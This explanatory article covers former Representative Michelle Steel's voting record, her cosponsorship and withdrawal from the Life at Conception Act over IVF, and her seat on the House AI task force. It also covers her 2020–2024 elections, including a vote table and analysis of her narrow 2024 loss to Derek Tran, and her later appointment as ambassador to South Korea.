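Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, lists 23 key votes from each of Steel's terms. In her first term, she voted with the majority of the House on 4 of them, which were two annual defense bills, health care for veterans exposed to toxic substances, and a government spending bill. In her second, she did so on 22, mainly because Republicans now decided what came to the floor. The exception was the October 2023 vote to remove McCarthy as speaker, which she opposed.

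The League of Conservation Voters gives Steel a lifetime score of 4 percent on the environment, because she took its side in 4 of the 109 votes it counted. The group picks the votes, and a Republican who puts energy production first will score badly. Steel often spoke up for her district's coast, and ProPublica lists an oil spill and beach restoration among the most distinctive topics in her press releases. The score is still a useful check on those releases because it shows that she seldom supported the wider environmental measures the group wanted.

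### The Life at Conception Act

Steel opposed abortion rights throughout her time in Congress. In 2021 she signed a brief asking the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and she voted against the Women's Health Protection Act, which would have protected abortion access under federal law.

She also cosponsored the Life at Conception Act, introduced in January 2023, which would have declared that the constitutional right to life applies to every human being from fertilization. The House bill had no exception for in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory. Clinics often create more embryos than a patient uses, then freeze or discard the rest. If each embryo has a right to life, discarding one could be illegal, and even freezing it could expose a clinic to lawsuits.

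This problem was largely theoretical until February 2024, when Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics there paused treatment. The ruling concerned a state law, and it was unclear how courts would apply the federal bill, but it showed that judges might take this kind of language literally.

Steel responded, "I do not support federal restrictions on IVF." She said that IVF had allowed her to start her own family and that nothing was more "pro-life" than helping people have children. In March 2024 she withdrew as a cosponsor. The bill never came to a vote, so her withdrawal had no effect on the law.

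A critic can argue that Steel should have seen the conflict with IVF when she signed on to the bill, since its wording had been the same for over a year. The critic can add that she withdrew only when the bill became a political danger, as she faced a close re-election race and IVF was suddenly a national issue. A supporter can reply that the ruling revealed a consequence she never intended, and that her own experience makes her support for IVF believable.

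She may well have supported IVF all along and also had an electoral reason to act quickly. The strongest criticism is that she signed on to a sweeping bill without addressing an obvious consequence. Her withdrawal is weak evidence of a broader change in her position on abortion, since the only objection she gave concerned IVF.

### The House AI Task Force

On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced a House task force on artificial intelligence. Johnson appointed Steel and 11 other members, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries appointed another 12. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the task force, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. It was to write a report on how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and what protections the public might need.

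House leaders said they had picked the AI task force's members from the committees that would handle AI legislation, which probably explains why Steel was on it. The California Hospital Association identified her as a member of the Ways and Means Health Subcommittee when it told hospitals about the task force. Some of her colleagues had a stronger background in AI. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying machine learning as a graduate student, according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*.

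The task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024, after Steel had lost her seat and less than three weeks before she left office. The report contains more than 80 recommendations. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Hakeem Jeffries's office, includes statements from Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu, but none from Steel.

Very little else connects her with AI policy. None of the ten bills and resolutions she introduced from April to October 2024 mentions AI in its title; two dealt with health care and foster children's mental health. AI is also missing from ProPublica's list of distinctive topics in her press releases, which includes telehealth, cargo ships and Huntington Beach. She may have contributed in private meetings or through her staff, but no public account describes what she did, so there is no good basis for crediting her with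 any particular recommendation.

Obernolte and Lieu continued the work after she left. In April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 proposals and acts on many of the report's recommendations, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office.

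## How did she win and lose her House seat, and what came next?

Steel ran for the House three times, winning in 2020 and 2022 and losing in 2024 by 653 votes. California's top-two primary and redistricting affected all of these races or how to interpret their results.

In a top-two primary, every candidate appears on one ballot and the two with the most votes advance to November, even if they belong to the same party. A House candidate who wins a majority in the primary must still run in November, whereas a candidate for county supervisor would win the seat outright. Because candidates from the same party split its vote, the party's combined share is a better guide to its strength than its leading candidate's share.

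After the 2020 census, an independent commission redrew California's congressional map, moving and renumbering most of the districts starting with the 2022 election. As a result, official lists show Steel succeeding the Democrat Katie Porter in the 45th district, although the two never ran against each other.

The table uses vote totals and campaign spending from Ballotpedia. The primary row adds together the votes for all the Republican candidates.

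| | 2020, 48th district | 2022, 45th district | 2024, 45th district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic opponent | Harley Rouda | Jay Chen | Derek Tran |
| Republican share in the primary | 50.6% | 56.9% | 54.9% |
| Steel's share in November | 51.1% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| Steel's votes | 201,738 | 113,960 | 157,611 |
| Opponent's votes | 193,362 | 103,466 | 158,264 |
| Steel's margin | +8,376 | +10,494 | −653 |
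| Steel's campaign spending | $6.3 million | $7.1 million | $10.3 million |

### 2020: beating Harley Rouda

The old 48th district ran along the Orange County coast and overlapped heavily with the area Steel represented as a supervisor. Republicans outnumbered Democrats there, but Rouda had taken the seat in 2018 from Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican who had served in Congress for 30 years.

Rouda led the March primary with 46.7 percent to Steel's 34.9. His lead was misleading because he was the only Democrat, while Steel split the Republican vote with three others, including Brian Burley, who took 12.1 percent. Together the four Republicans won a narrow majority, and Steel won almost the same share in November.

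The pandemic was a major issue. Steel campaigned against mask mandates, which she had also opposed as a supervisor. Rouda attacked her over the airport contracts. She aligned herself with President Trump and opposed abortion, same-sex marriage and a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. She raised $6.4 million, and Rouda raised about $6.2 million.

Joe Biden narrowly carried the district the same day, which suggests that some of his voters also chose Steel. Her victory made her one of the first three Korean American women elected to Congress, along with Young Kim, a California Republican, and Marilyn Strickland, a Washington Democrat, according to ABC News' *Democrat Derek Tran defeats GOP Rep. Michelle Steel*.

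### 2022: a new district and Jay Chen

Steel announced in December 2021 that she would run in the new 45th district. The district was mostly inland, covering parts of northern and western Orange County and a smaller area of Los Angeles County around Cerritos. It included Little Saigon but left out Newport Beach, Huntington Beach and most of the coast she had represented.

The new district was harder for a Republican to win. Democrats led by about five percentage points in party registration, and Biden had won the area by about six points in 2020. Asian Americans made up more than a third of its residents, compared with about a fifth in the old district. ABC News reported that the district "was specifically drawn to give Asian Americans a stronger voice".

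Chen, her opponent, was a Navy reserve officer and the son of immigrants from Taiwan. Steel's campaign portrayed him as sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party. One mailer showed him holding *The Communist Manifesto* in front of a class of children. The accusation was especially serious in a district where many Vietnamese American voters, or their parents, had fled a communist government.

The campaign defended its advertising by pointing out that in 2010 Chen, as a school board member, had supported a Confucius Classroom, a Chinese language and culture program with funding from an arm of the Chinese government. That was a fair subject for criticism, since a foreign government may expect influence in return for its money. But accepting money for language classes is poor evidence for the mailer's suggestion that Chen held communist beliefs.

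The advertisements led to protests, and critics said they exploited the suspicion that Asian Americans are loyal to foreign countries. Steel's campaign also accused Chen of prejudice, saying he had attacked her accent when he told supporters that people needed an interpreter to understand her. Chen said he had meant her political talking points.

Steel won by 4.8 points. Some sources give the result as 113,163 to 102,802, slightly lower than the totals in the table, probably because they used an incomplete count. The percentages are the same.

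She had outperformed her party's registration in the district, but only about 217,000 people voted in the House race, in a midterm year when Democrats held the White House. It is impossible to tell from the result whether, or how much, the advertising helped her.

### 2024: losing to Derek Tran

Steel won 54.9 percent in the March 2024 primary, and four Democrats divided the rest. Tran, a lawyer and Army veteran whose parents were refugees from Vietnam, took second place with 22,546 votes and advanced to the November ballot. He finished 367 votes ahead of Kim Nguyen-Penaloza, a Garden Grove council member.

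Steel's 54.9 percent in the March 2024 primary was a less secure majority than it looked. In 2022 the Republican share had fallen by 4.4 points between the primary and the general election. The same fall in 2024 would have left her with 50.5 percent, but her share fell by 5.0 points, to 49.9 percent. The number of voters also more than doubled, from 142,119 in March to 315,875 in November, so most November voters had not voted in the primary.

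#### The contest for Little Saigon

Both candidates worked hard for Vietnamese American votes. Steel had represented parts of the community for years, and her bill to honor Vietnam War veterans at a Westminster post office passed the House that September. Tran offered voters the chance to elect the first Vietnamese American to represent Little Saigon in Congress.

Steel, who was born in Seoul to Korean parents, responded, "I am more Vietnamese than my opponent." This was false as a statement about ancestry. It makes more sense as a claim that she had done more for the Vietnamese community than Tran had, which voters could judge from her record. But it also drew attention to Tran's Vietnamese ancestry, the advantage she was trying to play down.

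Her campaign again used communist imagery, sending voters mailers that pictured Tran beside Mao Zedong and a hammer and sickle. Each campaign accused the other of red-baiting, or discrediting opponents by linking them to communism. The Tran mailers had even less basis than the ones about Chen, who had at least voted for a program with Chinese government money. There is no visible evidence that Tran sympathized with communism, though his family history does not prove what he believes.

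#### The long count

Steel led in the early returns, but her lead shrank as the two counties counted mail ballots. California accepts ballots mailed by Election Day if they arrive within a week, and officials must check the signature on each envelope. Tran moved ahead 11 days after the election, according to KTLA, a Los Angeles television station.

Tran's lead then grew slowly. It was 545 votes after the November 23 count, according to Rafu Shimpo's *Most AAPI Incumbents Re-Elected to Congress* (2024). He declared victory when his lead reached 581 votes, with some ballots still uncounted, as LAist reported in *Derek Tran declares victory over Michelle Steel in closely watched House race*.

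Steel called Tran to concede at about noon on November 27, according to Tran's campaign, which LAist cited in *Republican Michelle Steel concedes 45th House seat to Democrat Derek Tran*. The Associated Press called the race at 1:03 p.m., when Tran led by 613 votes, according to Fox LA's *U.S. House District 45 Race*. It was the third-to-last House race to be called. The remaining ballots added 40 votes to Tran's lead, and Steel did not seek a recount.

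### Why did she lose?

Higher turnout best fits the totals. Almost 98,500 more people voted in the House race than in 2022. Steel gained 43,651 votes, but Tran won 54,798 more than Chen had, enough to turn Steel's 2022 lead of 10,494 into a loss. These are net changes, so they don't show how many people moved away, stayed home or switched parties. But presidential elections bring out many people who skip midterms, which was a risk for Steel in a district with more registered Democrats than Republicans.

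Steel had won with high turnout before. Her 2020 race had the most voters of the three, though it was in a more Republican district. The 45th had not turned against Republicans in general, either. Kamala Harris carried it only narrowly in 2024, a much weaker result than Biden's four years earlier. Trump did better there than he had in 2020, while Steel did worse than she had in the midterm.

Tran's background may have won him votes that Chen could not get, especially in Little Saigon. The district totals don't show whether people voted for Tran because of his family's history or would have supported any Democrat. Testing this would take precinct results from both elections or a survey of how Vietnamese American voters had changed their minds. His advantage over other possible Democrats is also uncertain, because Nguyen-Penaloza, who nearly beat him to second place, has Vietnamese heritage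 too.

The candidates' own spending is a weaker explanation for Steel's loss. Her campaign spent 45 percent more than it had in 2022, and about $65 per vote, compared with $31 in 2020. It also raised more than Tran's, but these figures leave out party committees and other outside groups, which spent heavily on both sides. Their money may have helped Tran catch up with a better-known incumbent.

Democrats also campaigned on abortion, and Steel's withdrawal from the Life at Conception Act in March 2024 gave them a recent example. But she already opposed abortion when she won in 2022, less than five months after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Abortion can help explain the different result in 2024 only if the dispute over IVF influenced additional voters, or if the people who voted only in 2024 cared more about the issue.

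The margin was so small that each of these explanations could be true. Steel would have kept her seat if 327 of Tran's voters, about one in every thousand people who voted, had chosen her instead. Tran's background, the IVF dispute, the mailers and the late news about Steel's meals contract could each have moved that many people. More than one of them could have been decisive, in the sense that Steel would have won without it.

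A larger electorate could account for most of the 11,147-vote change between Steel's 2022 lead and her 2024 deficit. Even small effects from the other factors would have been enough to matter, but the election results can't be used to rank them.

### After Congress

In February 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson appointed Steel to a commission studying a possible national museum of Asian American and Pacific Islander history. She entered the 2026 race for her old seat but withdrew before the June primary.

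President Trump nominated her as ambassador to South Korea on April 13, 2026, and the Senate confirmed her 55 to 39 on June 17. Two Democrats, Tim Kaine and Jeanne Shaheen, supported her, and both California senators opposed her (Samson, 2026, *Ex-Rep. Michelle Steel becomes 1st Korean American woman US ambassador to Seoul*). She presented her credentials to President Lee Jae Myung on August 12.

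When she arrived in July, Steel promised to carry out Trump's vision of a "stronger, safer and more prosperous" alliance. Some Koreans welcomed an ambassador with close ties to Trump, according to *New US envoy vows to advance Trump's vision for 'ironclad' Korea alliance* (Park, 2026). Critics objected that she had called dialogue with North Korea "capitulating", while Lee's government wants more of it. Protesters also accused her of shielding Coupang, an e-commerce company under investigation in South Korea over a huge data breach.

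Her public work that fall was mostly about trade. She discussed South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026), and visited a shipyard to promote cooperation. On November 10 she said American companies in South Korea must be able to compete on fair terms, which the business newspaper Edaily (2026) linked to the Coupang dispute. Ambassadors routinely speak up for their country's companies, so her statement is weak evidence for the protesters' charge. Later that month, according to Seo (2026) in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, a White House official said South Korea had broken a promise by fining Coupang.
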